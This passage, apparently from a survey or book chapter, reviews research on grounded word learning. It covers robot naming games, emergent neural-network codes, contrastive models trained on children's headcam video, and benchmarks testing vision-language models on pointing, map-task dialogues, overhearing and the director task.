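The remedy is limited because a robot computes its partner's view from its own model of the room. It can rotate the scene to its partner's viewpoint but can't add anything it hasn't seen. In the mug scene, a learner behind the cereal box could work out which side of the teacher the blue mug is on and still not know about the white one. At most, the learner could infer that the teacher can see a part of the table that the box hides.

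Steels and Loetzsch also print a record of 21 consecutive games, which shows that a success rate can hide differences in meaning. Sixteen games succeeded, but in three of these the speaker and hearer meant different things, one "moves rightward" and the other "ends on the right". The word "ganagu" had the first meaning for some robots and the second for others, and one robot did not know it. A ball that moves to the right usually ends up there, so the difference seldom mattered.

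### When the measurements disagree

A learner that doesn't compute its tutor's viewpoint can still learn something when the tutor sees the scene differently, and Spranger and Beuls measured how much. Two robots looked at about 1,000 scenes made up from 20 objects of various colours, shapes and sizes, and took 17 measurements of each object. The robots disagreed about an object's position because they measured it from different places, and they disagreed slightly about its colour and shape.

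A simulated tutor knew 100 words. Each word had a typical example, p, and a set of weights, w, which were 1 for the measurements that mattered to the word and 0 for the rest. The tutor judged how well a word fitted an object, o, by the distance

distance = √( w₁(o₁ − p₁)² + w₂(o₂ − p₂)² + … + w₁₇(o₁₇ − p₁₇)² )

and said the five words with the smallest distances. The learner heard these words while perceiving just that one object, and later had to produce the right words for new observations. Its score was 100 if it gave all of the tutor's words and no others. If it gave five words and four were right, it scored 80 for that object.

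Spranger and Beuls tried a dozen standard learning programs. A small neural network scored 92 when tutor and learner had the same measurements, and 71 when the tutor used one robot's measurements and the learner used the other's. Every program scored lower when the measurements differed, by 13 to 27 points.

In simulations where tutor and learner had the same measurements, the best programs' performance fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of measurements grew tenfold, up to 10,000. Several programs did equally well whether words depended on a few measurements or on all of them. A long list of candidate meanings therefore seems manageable for a learner with plenty of labelled examples, but every program did worse when tutor and learner perceived things differently. Spranger and Beuls don't give separate scores for position and colour words, so it is only a reasonable guess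 that words involving position caused most of that loss.

Their tutor gave them a lot of help, supplying the right words for thousands of observations. *Grounded Lexicon Acquisition* (2016) describes humanoid robots that learned English spatial words from robot tutors without direct access to the tutors' meanings or models of the scene. They learned several systems of spatial words, including absolute ones, which in ordinary language are words like "north". These words don't change with the speaker's viewpoint, but a learner has to know which way north is.

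### A code that works on noise

Steels chose what his agents measured, so they could only form categories that people can understand, such as "low" or "large in area". Neural networks can learn which features of an image to use. In 2017 Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni trained pairs of networks on a game much like Steels's. The sender receives two photographs, one of them marked as the target. It sends one symbol to the receiver, which must choose the target from the two photographs. Training rewards both networks when the receiver is right and gives them no other information about what the symbols should mean.

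The networks become good at this without necessarily inventing words for the things in the photographs. In *How Agents See Things* (2018), Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni looked at how the networks represented the images. Sender and receiver had come to represent them in almost exactly the same way, but these representations didn't capture what kinds of object the photographs showed. The networks could even play the game successfully with images of pure noise.

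A simple code shows how this can happen. Suppose the sender describes only the brightness of the target's top left corner, using ten symbols for ten equally common levels. The receiver picks the image whose corner matches. It has to guess only when the corners of both images have the same level, which happens one time in ten, so it is right 95% of the time. The code works just as well for noise as for photographs of dogs and mugs. Real networks may use much more complicated codes, but a high score doesn't rule out a code of this kind.

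The corner code works because both networks receive the same image. It would often fail with two different photographs of the same mug, since the corners would no longer match. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021), Roberto Dessì, Eugene Kharitonov and Baroni trained networks on separately altered versions of each image, for example with different crops and colours. Their code was partly interpretable, and the networks could use it for kinds of object that were absent from training.

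Different views make words harder to agree on, but they can also make the surviving words better. Steels and colleagues saw this tendency in the Talking Heads experiment, where words that worked from different angles outlasted those that didn't. The tendency also fits the redundancy condition for natural latents, since a code for two different views has to rely on something that each view reveals on its own. People might not recognise what such a code picks out, because two crops of a photograph may also share a texture or a type of background.

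Agents can therefore pick the right object without sharing a word's meaning with each other or with people. "Ganagu" meant different things to the robots that used it. Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks agreed with each other very closely, but on something that a person looking at the photographs would not have in mind. To test whether a machine shares a person's concept of a mug, an experimenter has to rule out both failures by using cases where the likely alternative meanings would lead to different choices.

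### Whether language needs shared meanings

In *Language without shared meaning*, Kabbach and Herbelot (2022) argue that people, like these robots, get by with different meanings for the same words. As they use the terms, communication requires a shared meaning and coordination does not, and they argue that language is for coordination. People never have access to each other's concepts and can observe only whether they openly disagree. They therefore negotiate how to use words, and each person can satisfy the same constraints on use with different concepts. Two people can agree that kittens are cute without agreeing on what makes something cute or how old a cat can be and still count as a kitten.

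One familiar reply is that speakers need only similar concepts, not identical ones. Kabbach and Herbelot object that this replaces one problem with another, because it is unclear how similar the concepts must be. Another reply is that people bring their concepts into line as they talk. Kabbach and Herbelot challenge this with their 2021 computer models of word meaning. Making two models agree on part of their vocabulary didn't necessarily make them more similar overall, and the models often reached agreement by using features peculiar to each. Kabbach and Herbelot accept that this shows only what could be true of people.

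They also suggest that differences between people's concepts are useful. A group whose members think differently is more likely to solve a new problem, and once one member finds a solution, the others can copy it without thinking the same way. This is still a hypothesis. They draw on a study of toolmaking in which more varied ways of combining actions led to more varied tools, but they acknowledge that the study offers little evidence about how inventions spread.

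New cases pose the most serious difficulty for their view. Suppose "lu" means "low" to one person and "left" to another, and both meanings fit everything they have talked about so far. In new scenes where height and side vary independently, they will disagree on half the shapes, so the chance that they agree on ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000. Yet two people who learned "mug" from different mugs agree on hundreds that neither had seen before, which would be a remarkable coincidence if their rules for using the word had little in common. The history of "bozopite" suggests how such rules converge, since each situation that separates two meanings adds a constraint and leaves fewer ways to satisfy them all. Agreement on new cases is therefore good evidence about another person's concept, even though nobody can check that concept directly.

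Kabbach and Herbelot could answer that a concept is more than a rule for applying a word, and that each person's concept of a kitten includes memories and feelings that nobody else has. They would surely be right, but if a word's meaning is just that rule, two people can share the meaning of "kitten" and still think very differently about kittens. Their example of the kitten's age is a bigger problem, because the rules themselves differ, and people live with many such differences.

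How much a difference in meaning matters depends on the situations people are likely to encounter. Steels mentions drivers who can't tell red from green and so recognise a red traffic light by its position at the top. They stop when everyone else does at an ordinary junction, but the difference would matter if the lights hung sideways.

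## Neural networks trained on what a child saw and heard

The robots and networks in these games made up their own words, but a child has to learn words that other people already use. A neural network can stand in for the child. Researchers train it on video and speech recorded by cameras that children wore on their heads. The researchers can then change one thing about the network, such as how well it recognises objects, and train it again on the same recordings, which nobody can do with a child.

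### Matching frames with utterances

These models learn by contrastive training on pairs, each made up of a video frame and what somebody was saying at about that moment. An image network turns each frame into a list of several hundred numbers, v, and a language network turns each utterance into a list of the same length, u. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score, v·u. Training raises the score of frames and utterances that occurred together and lowers the score of mismatched ones.

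The networks work through the data in batches of N pairs. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the loss, the quantity that training reduces, for matching each frame to its utterance:

L(frame) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

Here i runs over the frames in the batch and j over all its utterances. The fraction in square brackets is the probability the model gives to the right utterance for frame i. The number τ, which they set to 0.07, determines how much small differences in similarity affect this probability. A second loss matches each utterance to its frame in the same way, and the total loss is the average of the two.

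Suppose a batch has four frame-utterance pairs, and one of the frames shows a ball on a sofa. If all four utterances are equally similar to this frame, the right one gets a probability of 25%, and the frame's loss is 1.39. If the right utterance has a similarity of 0.5 and the others 0.4, its probability rises to 58% and the loss falls to 0.54. If its similarity is 0.6 and the others stay at 0.4, the probability is 85% and the loss is 0.16.

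Nothing in a pair shows which part of the frame goes with which word. "Get the ball" might go with the ball, the sofa or the rug. But the sofa is also in view when people talk about lunch, and training then pushes "ball" away from frames with a sofa in them. With enough data and flexible enough networks, the similarity approaches

v·u/τ ≈ log [ P(frame and utterance together) / (P(frame) × P(utterance)) ] + constant

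which is high for sights and utterances that occur together more often than they would by chance. This is a form of cross-situational learning, because the model finds a word's meaning from what recurs when people say it. Unlike a simple tally, it also compares situations with and without the word.

### One child, then three

In 2024 it was an open question whether this could work on a single child's experience. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video of one child's life between 6 and 25 months of age, about 1% of the child's waking hours. The video contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances. The image network first learned from the video without any words, and contrastive training then connected it with the speech.

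To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, and it chose the picture most similar to the word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. One test used 22 words and frames from the child's video, and the other used 64 words and photographs of single objects on a white background.

| Model | Child's own frames | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
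| Same, but with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, but with an untrained image network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |

Shuffling the pairs brought the model's accuracy down to chance, so its learning had depended on which words and sights occurred together. It did almost as well as CLIP on the child's own frames. It did much worse on the new photographs, where it scored only about ten points above chance and chose correctly more than half the time for only 16 of the 64 words.

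The model could associate a word with the wrong thing if that thing was often in view when people said the word. People mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, and the model came to associate both "hand" and "sand" with sand.

Vong and colleagues also trained a model on frames that people had labelled directly. Comparing the two models, they conservatively estimate that one labelled frame is worth at least seven examples from natural speech. So naming things one by one would speed up this kind of learning, but the model could learn without it.

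Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children, including the first one. They used software to transcribe the speech and trained a separate model on each child's recordings. The best models scored 51%, 49% and 43% when tested on 41 words with frames from the same child's video. After watching some of the videos from the child whose model scored lowest, the researchers suspected that the speech matched the child's view less often. The parents were often talking to each other about something the child wasn't looking at.

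Training on about three times as much speech from the first child raised the score on the original 22 words only from 57% to 63%. The gain might have been small because the additional recordings showed the same home and toys, or because the image network limited the model's performance.

### What better vision adds

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, separated these possibilities with a much larger collection, 2,441 hours of mainly English video from 48 children in the BabyView project. The video gave about 1.7 million pairs of frames and utterances. They kept the image network fixed during contrastive training, so the model learned only a list of numbers for each of 15,608 words and a single layer connecting those lists to the image network's output. The model divided each frame into 16 regions and used the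 one that best matched the utterance.

The researchers could then swap one image network for another. Some had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images and others from the BabyView video alone, all without labels. The test used 60 common nouns and again offered four photographs of objects to choose from.

The model scored 81.6% with the largest internet-trained network. Models using networks trained on the children's own video scored far lower at every amount of data, though they were clearly above chance when they had plenty of pairs to learn from. Frank and colleagues plot these lower scores without giving the numbers, and describe them as matching those of Vong and Lake's work. Drawing the same number of pairs from one or a few children instead of many made no meaningful difference.

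The test photographs resemble internet images, which might have given the internet-trained networks an unfair advantage. To check this, the researchers made another test from 603 frames from the BabyView videos that they had excluded for not being mainly in English. The internet-trained networks still did clearly better.

Both kinds of model received the same words paired with the same frames, so the difference comes from how they represent what is in view. Before the model received any words, the internet-trained network had sorted images into groups close to those that English nouns name. The model then needed only one simple layer and a list of numbers for each word to link words to those groups. A word is easy to learn once the learner divides the world as the teacher does. This supports Wentworth and Lorell's view that children must find most of their candidate meanings before anyone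 names them.

It supports that view only up to a point, because no child learns to see from 1.7 billion photographs, which would take almost 120 years of a child's waking life to look through at one per second. People also tend to photograph things they have names for and put them in the middle of the picture, so some of the match between the network's groups and English nouns may come from how people take photographs. The low scores with children's video don't show that the video contains too little information, because a different way of learning from it might work better, and children may start with a visual system that evolution has already shaped. Frank and colleagues leave open whether children develop good visual representations before they learn words or at the same time.

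It is also unclear what the weaker networks lack. When the researchers averaged a network's representations of all the test photographs of an object, such as a ball, nearly every photograph of that object was closer to this average than to the averages for the other objects in its trial. This was also true of the networks trained on children's video. The averages included the photograph being tested, which makes the task easier, but the result suggests that these networks can tell a ball from a shoe on a white background. Their difficulty may be finding the ball on a floor covered with toys.

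### The moments when speech matches the view

The other main result concerns which pairs the model learned from. Frank and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's commercial vision-language model, rate how strongly each utterance referred to an object visible in its frame. It rated 10% of the pairs as aligned, meaning that the utterance referred to such an object. The utterance named the object in 7% of all pairs, and most of the other aligned pairs contained remarks such as "look at that!" Two people checked a sample of 1,500 pairs, and their judgements suggest that the true share of aligned pairs is about 16%. They disagreed with each other on 12% of the sample, so neither the 10% nor the 16% is exact. Both estimates are close to the 12.6% that Tan and colleagues found in a smaller set of BabyView recordings.

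Training on only the aligned pairs, about 172,000 of them, gave a score of 88.8%, better than training on everything. When the researchers removed these pairs and trained on the other 1.5 million, the score fell dramatically. Removing the same number of unaligned pairs instead, with utterances of similar length and nouns of similar frequency, slightly improved the score, so utterance length and noun frequency don't explain the drop. Most of what the model learned came from moments when the speaker was talking about something in the child's view.

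Tsutsui, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning*, had found something similar with eye trackers. They recorded 34 infants and parents playing with 24 toys, and trained an image network to name the toys from what was in view when parents named them. They blurred each frame away from the point where the infant was looking, as the eye does. They then compared 298 namings when the infant looked steadily at the named toy with 298 when the infant looked steadily at another toy. The network named 39.3% of test photographs correctly after training on the first set and 8.4% after training on the second, while guessing would give about 4%. This suggests that a child learns much less from hearing a toy's name while looking at a different toy, even if the named one is only a few centimetres away.

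The 88.8% figure probably overstates what a child could gain by ignoring unhelpful speech. Gemini could match "cup" to a cup because it had already been trained on English. A child who doesn't know the word needs some other sign that this is a moment to learn from, such as the parent's gaze, a gesture, or the timing that Trueswell and colleagues studied. Frank and colleagues suggest building models that learn on their own which utterances are useful.

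The rest of the speech has some use too. The researchers compared how similar nouns were in the model with how related people rated them. The correlation was 0.31 at best, and it was lower for models trained only on aligned pairs. A program that learned from the transcripts alone reached 0.45. Talk about absent things does little to connect the word "cow" with cows, but it helps show that cows are related to milk.

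### Why the models' learning curves look different

To compare the models with children, Frank and colleagues assumed that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year and hears 697 utterances an hour, the average in their recordings. By this measure, the whole collection amounts to about seven months of life. They estimated children's scores from parents' reports of which words their children knew, assuming that a child would get known words right and guess the others. A child who knew 20 of the 40 words in this comparison would therefore score 62.5%.

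The models began to learn from small amounts of data and improved gradually. One-year-olds knew few of the words, although they had already had more hours of experience than the models. Over the next year, the children improved much faster than the models. The researchers found the same difference on a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, where the best model scored only 48%. The recordings lacked 17 of that test's 159 words, which explains only part of the low score.

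The models saw their pairs in random order and went through them 20 times, so the curves show how results depend on the amount of data, not how learning develops over time. Parents may also fail to notice that an infant understands a word. Even so, the difference in shape is large, and it means matching words with sights doesn't by itself produce the rapid growth of the second year. Frank and colleagues suggest that children's memory, attention, visual concepts and understanding of other people may all be improving at the same time.

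The internet-trained models may have an early lead because they start with visual categories that a child is still forming. If so, a child could hear "ball" for months with little effect, then learn the word from a few namings once the category had formed. The experiments with buckets suggest that at about this age children also get better at working out what a speaker means, so we can't tell from the models' results how much each change contributes.

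### Finding objects first

If networks trained on children's video struggle because the scenes are cluttered, separating the objects before matching them with words should help. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues tested this in *Objects Before Words* (2026), using the recordings from Vong's first study. Their system, BabyMind, uses an image-segmentation program to outline candidate objects in several frames from around the time of an utterance. It links outlines that seem to show the same object across frames, then matches the utterance with both this set of objects and a whole frame. It can also match the utterance with a blank entry, in case the speaker wasn't talking about anything in view.

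On 15 of the original words, the average score rose from 70.2% to 72.8%. The improvement was largest for things that are often small or partly hidden. "Basket" rose from 29% to 42%, "foot" from 26% to 39% and "hand" from 23% to 31%. "Ball" fell from 86% to 75%, perhaps because bad outlines interfered with a word that the model could already learn from the whole frame. Removing the step that matches utterances with objects almost eliminated the gain, but removing the links between frames lowered the score only to 72.1%.

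These scores come from a single training run of each model and 1,500 test trials, so chance could account for some of the average gain. The outlines also come from a program that was not trained on the child's recordings, so the model gets information from outside them. The results suggest that knowing where one object ends and another begins is useful. But a learner can outline a mug perfectly and still not group it with other mugs, and the results give little reason to think that outlines would close most of the gap that Frank and colleagues found.

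### Living through the recordings once

The models in Vong's first study went through the child's recordings up to 400 times in shuffled order. Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that this undermines any conclusion about children, who live through each experience once. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, responded with BabyCL, a model that receives the video in its original order. It divides the video into events of about three minutes, stores some of them, and keeps training on a mixture of new and stored material. It learns about images in general as well as their links with words.

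| Training on the same child's recordings | Score on 22 words |
|---|---|
| Once through, with nothing stored | 27.5% |
| Once through, with stored material but without BabyCL's other methods | 36.4% |
| BabyCL | 43.4% |
| Shuffled, 400 times through | 57.3% |

The model learned almost nothing from a single pass without storage, which supports Bowers's criticism of the original method. BabyCL recovers about half of the difference between that result and repeated training, but it stores up to 60% of the video to do so. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the store of images to 12%, BabyCL was only about one point ahead of the simpler method in the second row. Replay is not unreasonable in itself, since children also remember past events and presumably go over them, but no child keeps an exact copy of more than half of what they have seen.

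### What the models can't do or show

All these models learn from recordings of what someone else chose to look at. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model benefits from the child's actions and attention, for example when a toddler holds a toy up to their face and the parent names it. But the model can't pick up a toy to see it better, follow a point to something outside the frame, or ask what a word means. In the mug scene, a child could walk round the cereal box, but a model trained on the recording has only the view from behind it.

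If a child at a sandpit offered sand when asked for a hand, the parent would probably notice and say something. The model's training recordings stay the same whatever mistakes it makes. They may therefore contain fewer useful moments for the model than a conversation would, because the parents fitted their speech to what the child understood, not to what the model had learned.

The tests cover mostly concrete nouns that small children often hear. The models in Frank and colleagues' study ignore word order, so they couldn't use sentence structure to learn a word like "think". Vong and Lake tried language networks that make more use of context and found no consistent benefit, but they tested single words, where context can't help much. The BabyView families are also fairly similar to one another. Many have high incomes, and they recorded mostly at home.

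Choosing among four pictures is also a weak test of whether a model gives a word the same meaning as its teachers do. In one published example, the word is "ball" and the other pictures show a cat, a couch and a car. A model that applied "ball" to anything round would pass, though it would also call an orange a ball. Using new photographs does at least test whether the model extends a word beyond the objects in the recordings, while the toy tests with children often didn't test extension to new objects. Researchers would have to include pictures of things like oranges to find out where the model stops applying the word.

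## Tests of current AI models on pointing and unshared views

Someone wearing smart glasses can now point at a mug and ask an AI model "What is this?" The models tested already have the word "mug" from their training, so the tests mostly concern whether they can find the object being pointed at. A model that picks the wrong object can't learn the right meaning from pointing and naming, however well it reasons afterwards.

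### Following the finger

*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoPoint-Bench, a test built from images that show a scene from the pointing person's viewpoint. Most of the images come from a simulator, which picks an object in one of 1,838 virtual scenes, places a virtual person nearby, and turns a virtual hand until its index finger points at the object. The simulator then extends a line from the fingertip and discards the image if the line hits something else first, so that the right answer is clear. For the real images, eight volunteers wore smart glasses in shops, flats, streets and zoos, pointed at things that interested them, and named them aloud.

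The questions refer to the object as "the object I am pointing at", "that thing over there" or simply "this". They ask what it is, what it is for, where it is or what is written on it, and some are trick questions with a false premise. A generative model wrote the questions for the simulated images, and people checked the test set and corrected errors in about 3% of them. Some questions are multiple choice. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the model's answers to the others on a scale from 0 to 1.

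| Who or what answered | Simulated images | Real images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2% | 71.8% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8% | 66.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after extra training | 81.4% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| Random guessing (choice questions only) | 31.1% | 28.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. In most of them, the model had either chosen something next to the finger or ignored the hand and chosen something conspicuous. Less often, it had found the right object but reasoned badly about it.

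The first mistake is easy to make with a flat image, because a finger points along a line into the room, and the object at the end of that line may be far from the fingertip in the picture. In one example that both models got wrong, a person points at a white jacket, but the finger appears closer to a brown one from the camera's position.

Such errors could harm word learning more than random ones, because they can favour the same wrong object each time. If a saucer always lies next to the fingertip in the image when the teacher points at the mug, a model that picks the object closest to the fingertip will pair "dax" with the saucer, like the counting learner who saw the saucer more often than the mug.

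### Training on simulated hands

Extra training on the simulated images raised the overall score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, from 58.2% to 77.8%. It gained 23 percentage points on new simulated images and 14 on real ones, so about 60% of the improvement carried over. On real images, it then matched Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training, but remained 24 points behind people. Li and colleagues think that real pointing and backgrounds vary in ways the simulator doesn't cover.

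Some of the gain may have little to do with pointing. On real images, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 53% to 89% on the trick questions, but only from 48% to 60% on basic ones, such as what the object is or what colour it is. An older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, went from 69% to 95% on the trick questions and improved by one percentage point on the basic ones. The researchers think the large gains on trick questions show that the models learned the geometry of pointing, but LLaVA's results suggest that training taught it to expect tricks.

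Mentioning the gesture didn't reliably help either. On simulated images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on questions with the phrase "the object I am pointing at" and 60% on questions with "this", though the questions may have differed in other ways. On real images, the two wordings gave almost the same score.

### Two more pointing tests

In a second benchmark, EgoPoint-Ground, the model draws a box around the object being pointed at instead of answering a question. Li, Liu and colleagues collected its 15,338 images (*Beyond Language*, 2026), and nearly two-thirds of them contain at least two objects of the same kind. The model receives the image, the position of the hand in it, and a vague phrase such as "that boy". An answer is correct if the overlap between the model's box and the right one is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. On real images, people were correct 92% of the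 time and the best existing open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, 70%.

The researchers then had Qwen3-VL work in steps. It estimated the finger's direction, extended a line from the hand, dropped every object the line missed, and checked the remaining ones against the phrase. This raised the score to 82% without further training, so part of the difficulty seems to be getting a model to use geometry it can already handle.

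The same study tested how much the phrase and the hand's position each contribute. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B found 57% of the objects with neither, 61% with the position alone, 68% with the phrase alone and 70% with both. People scored about 92% with either one. The hand was still visible in the image in every condition, so the model may have reached 57% by locating the hand without being given its position, or because people tend to point at things that stand out. Erasing the hand from the images would distinguish these explanations.

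*Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 real video clips. GPT-5 scored 62.6% and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 67.5%, while guessing would give 26.2%. GPT-5 did much better at identifying a single object (76%) than at answering questions about the order of several pointing gestures (54%).

Video seems to contain useful information that a still image lacks. When the researchers gave InternVL3-8B, another open model, only the clearest frame of each pointing gesture, its score on identifying the object fell from 66% to 61%. Training the model on the clips and questions alone raised its score to 69%. The score rose to 75% when they also trained it to take in the 3D positions of 21 points on the hand, which they reconstructed with separate software. Typing the same coordinates into the prompt as text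 made no difference.

These three benchmarks appeared in March and April 2026, and the newest commercial models they tested are from the Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 generation. OpenAI has since released the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families. The scores show what was difficult for models of that time, and the gains from a little training or a better procedure suggest that the difficulty was not fundamental.

### Two people with different maps

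Following a point is enough only when both people can see the same things. The MapTask dialogues, a 1991 collection, record what happens when people see different things. Two people each have a map that the other can't see. The giver's map has a route marked on it, and the giver describes the route so that the follower can draw it. The maps differ slightly. A landmark may be missing from one map, have a different name on each ("white water" on one, "rapids" on the other), or appear twice on one and once on the other.

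Suppose the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has only the lower one. The giver says "the parked van" and means the upper one. The follower finds the lower one and says "okay". Neither can tell from this exchange that they have different vans in mind.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) uses 13,077 expressions like "the parked van" from 128 of these dialogues. For each expression, annotators had separately recorded which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener thought the speaker meant. The two landmarks matched in 72% of cases. Nearly all the rest were pending, meaning the listener had not yet settled on a landmark, and only 239 were misunderstandings like the one with the vans.

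The researchers gave models a dialogue with one expression marked and asked whether the two speakers had the same landmark in mind. The dialogue included some of what the speakers said after that expression. The researchers tested five small open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and studied Qwen3-VL-8B most closely. The next table shows how often that model was right on matched and unmatched cases, and how often it answered "yes" overall.

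| What the model received besides the dialogue | Matched cases right | Unmatched cases right | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 68% | 52% |
| Both maps | 82% | 52% | 73% |
| Giver's map only | 88% | 44% | 79% |
| Follower's map only | 87% | 41% | 79% |
| List of the landmarks on each map | 76% | 53% | 68% |
| Written description of how the maps differ | 81% | 53% | 72% |
| Two blank grey images | 22% | 91% | 18% |
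| Maps with landmarks from an unrelated pair | 22% | 88% | 19% |

With both maps, the model recognised many more matches but also missed many more mismatches. Its overall accuracy rose from 61% to 74%, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 72%. The average of its accuracy on matches and its accuracy on mismatches is a fairer measure, and this rose only from 63% to 67%. So the maps helped the model tell matches from mismatches, but they mainly made it answer "yes" more often.

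The last four rows are controls. Blank and unrelated images had the opposite effect, so images as such did not cause the shift. A written list of landmarks had nearly the same effect as the maps, so the shift comes from information about which landmarks are there, whether the model gets it from a picture or from text. One map produced a stronger shift than two, probably because a model with both can compare them and find the second van.

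Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats things the two people could both refer to as things they have already agreed on. A van on both maps becomes common ground only when they have established in conversation that they mean the same one. Other results fit this explanation. Giving the model more of the dialogue helped about half as much when it had the maps, as if it relied on them instead. It was also more confident with the maps, and on unmatched cases that confidence was further from its accuracy.

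A landmark that appears once on each map is evidence that the two people mean the same thing, and most expressions match, so a tendency to answer "yes" isn't unreasonable in itself. The mistake is giving this evidence too much weight before the listener has responded. If the researchers are right, most of the additional errors should concern landmarks that both maps show, and few should concern landmarks that only one map shows.

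Three of the other four models also answered "yes" more often when they had the maps, but Qwen3-VL-4B did so less often, dropping from 37% to 23%. Gemma-3-12B, the largest, answered "yes" in only 23% of cases even with both maps. The Gemma models made more mistakes in reading the hand-drawn maps, which may be part of the reason. Results from models this small are little evidence of how the leading commercial systems would handle the same dialogues.

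### Listening without taking part

In the MapTask study, the model is an overhearer: it gets every word of the conversation but can't join in. People find this role hard too. In a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, one person described cards for another to find. The partners made almost no mistakes, but overhearers who listened from the beginning got only about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. People who began listening in the third round did worst, at 68% to 73%. By then the partners had agreed on short names for the cards, and the latecomers had missed the conversations that explained them.

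In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a similar task, using unpublished conversations from 2001. In those conversations, ten pairs of students matched pictures of baskets and dogs, with four rounds of each. In each round, one student had 13 pictures and had to find the ten that the other described. Every pair matched all the pictures correctly, and they used about half as many words in the second round as in the first.

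The models read the transcripts and tried to pick out the same pictures. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 46% and 77% correct, depending on the round and the pictures, and the open models never exceeded 43%. None of the seven improved consistently from round to round. Telling GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B the right answers after each round made no significant difference, and giving them all four transcripts at once made them worse from the second round on.

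Schober and Clark's overhearers are a better comparison for the models than the students, who got perfect scores but could talk to each other. The overhearers had different cards, though. The best models came close to the overhearers who started listening late, but the models had the full transcript and could reread it.

Part of the models' difficulty seems to have been finding where one description ended and the next began. When the researchers cut the first-round transcripts into separate descriptions, GPT-4o's score rose by 16 points for dogs, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's rose by 13 for dogs and 17 for baskets. GPT-4o's gain for baskets was only 4 points, which could be chance. All seven models are now several generations old. The comparison across rounds is the part most worth repeating with newer models, because it tests whether a model can learn what two people have come to mean by a phrase.

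An overhearer also can't ask which van the speaker means. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, a benchmark from August 2026, a director and a matcher work together over several rounds. They share a set of target images, and the matcher may have others that the director can't see.

### The director task with newer models

Researchers have tested more recent models on versions of the director task, in which adults often reach for an object the speaker can't see. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, showed nine commercial and open models a table with coloured blocks and a partition that hid one block from a director. If the hidden block is the largest and the director says "move the largest block", the right choice is the largest one the director can see.

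The models correctly identified which blocks the director could see 71% of the time. When asked which block to move, they were right 12% of the time and usually chose the one hidden from the director. On this second question, Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 scenes right, Claude Opus 4.7 got one, and the other seven models got none. In a control where the right block was the largest or smallest in the model's own view, all seven models tested got at least 11 of 12 right, so trouble seeing the blocks doesn't explain the low scores.

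Several models did much better when they were first asked what the director could see. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each went from no correct answers to ten, and Gemini 3.5 Flash went from none to all 12, while GPT-5.4 stayed at none. This suggests that some models can work out another person's view but need a reminder to use it.

In October 2026, Guo, Ren and colleagues contradicted that conclusion in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, which found that the same reminder can make models worse. They used 160 scenes with numbered blocks and asked each model about every scene five times. Without the reminder, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of their replies. When the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see, that share rose by 12 to 88 percentage points across the six, even though the models mostly answered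 the question correctly. Asking how many blocks were on the table had little effect on the GPT models, so the rise wasn't caused simply by adding a question.

Guo and colleagues think that the first question changes how the model interprets the second. After a question about what the director can see, "Which number will you move?" may seem to be about the model's own view. Survey respondents also interpret questions in light of earlier ones. Two results fit this explanation. When the second question was which block the director meant, asking about the director's view first made almost no difference to the GPT models. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B settled on the largest block in its own view in 12% of cases without the first question and in 39% with it, often after correctly stating what the director could see.

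GPT-5.5 got none of Zhang and colleagues' 12 scenes right when asked directly, yet it rarely chose the hidden block when Guo and colleagues tested it. Guo and colleagues let the models reason before answering and told them exactly when the director can see a block, whereas Zhang and colleagues' main results are for models answering without step-by-step reasoning. Either difference could matter, and Zhang and colleagues report that several of their models did much better when allowed to reason. A single score on this task is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers posed the question.

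The newest results are also much better. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable widely available model, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, including those to the troublesome first question. The other models needed only an added sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and so can't be referring to them. With that sentence, fewer than 1% of replies described the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block.

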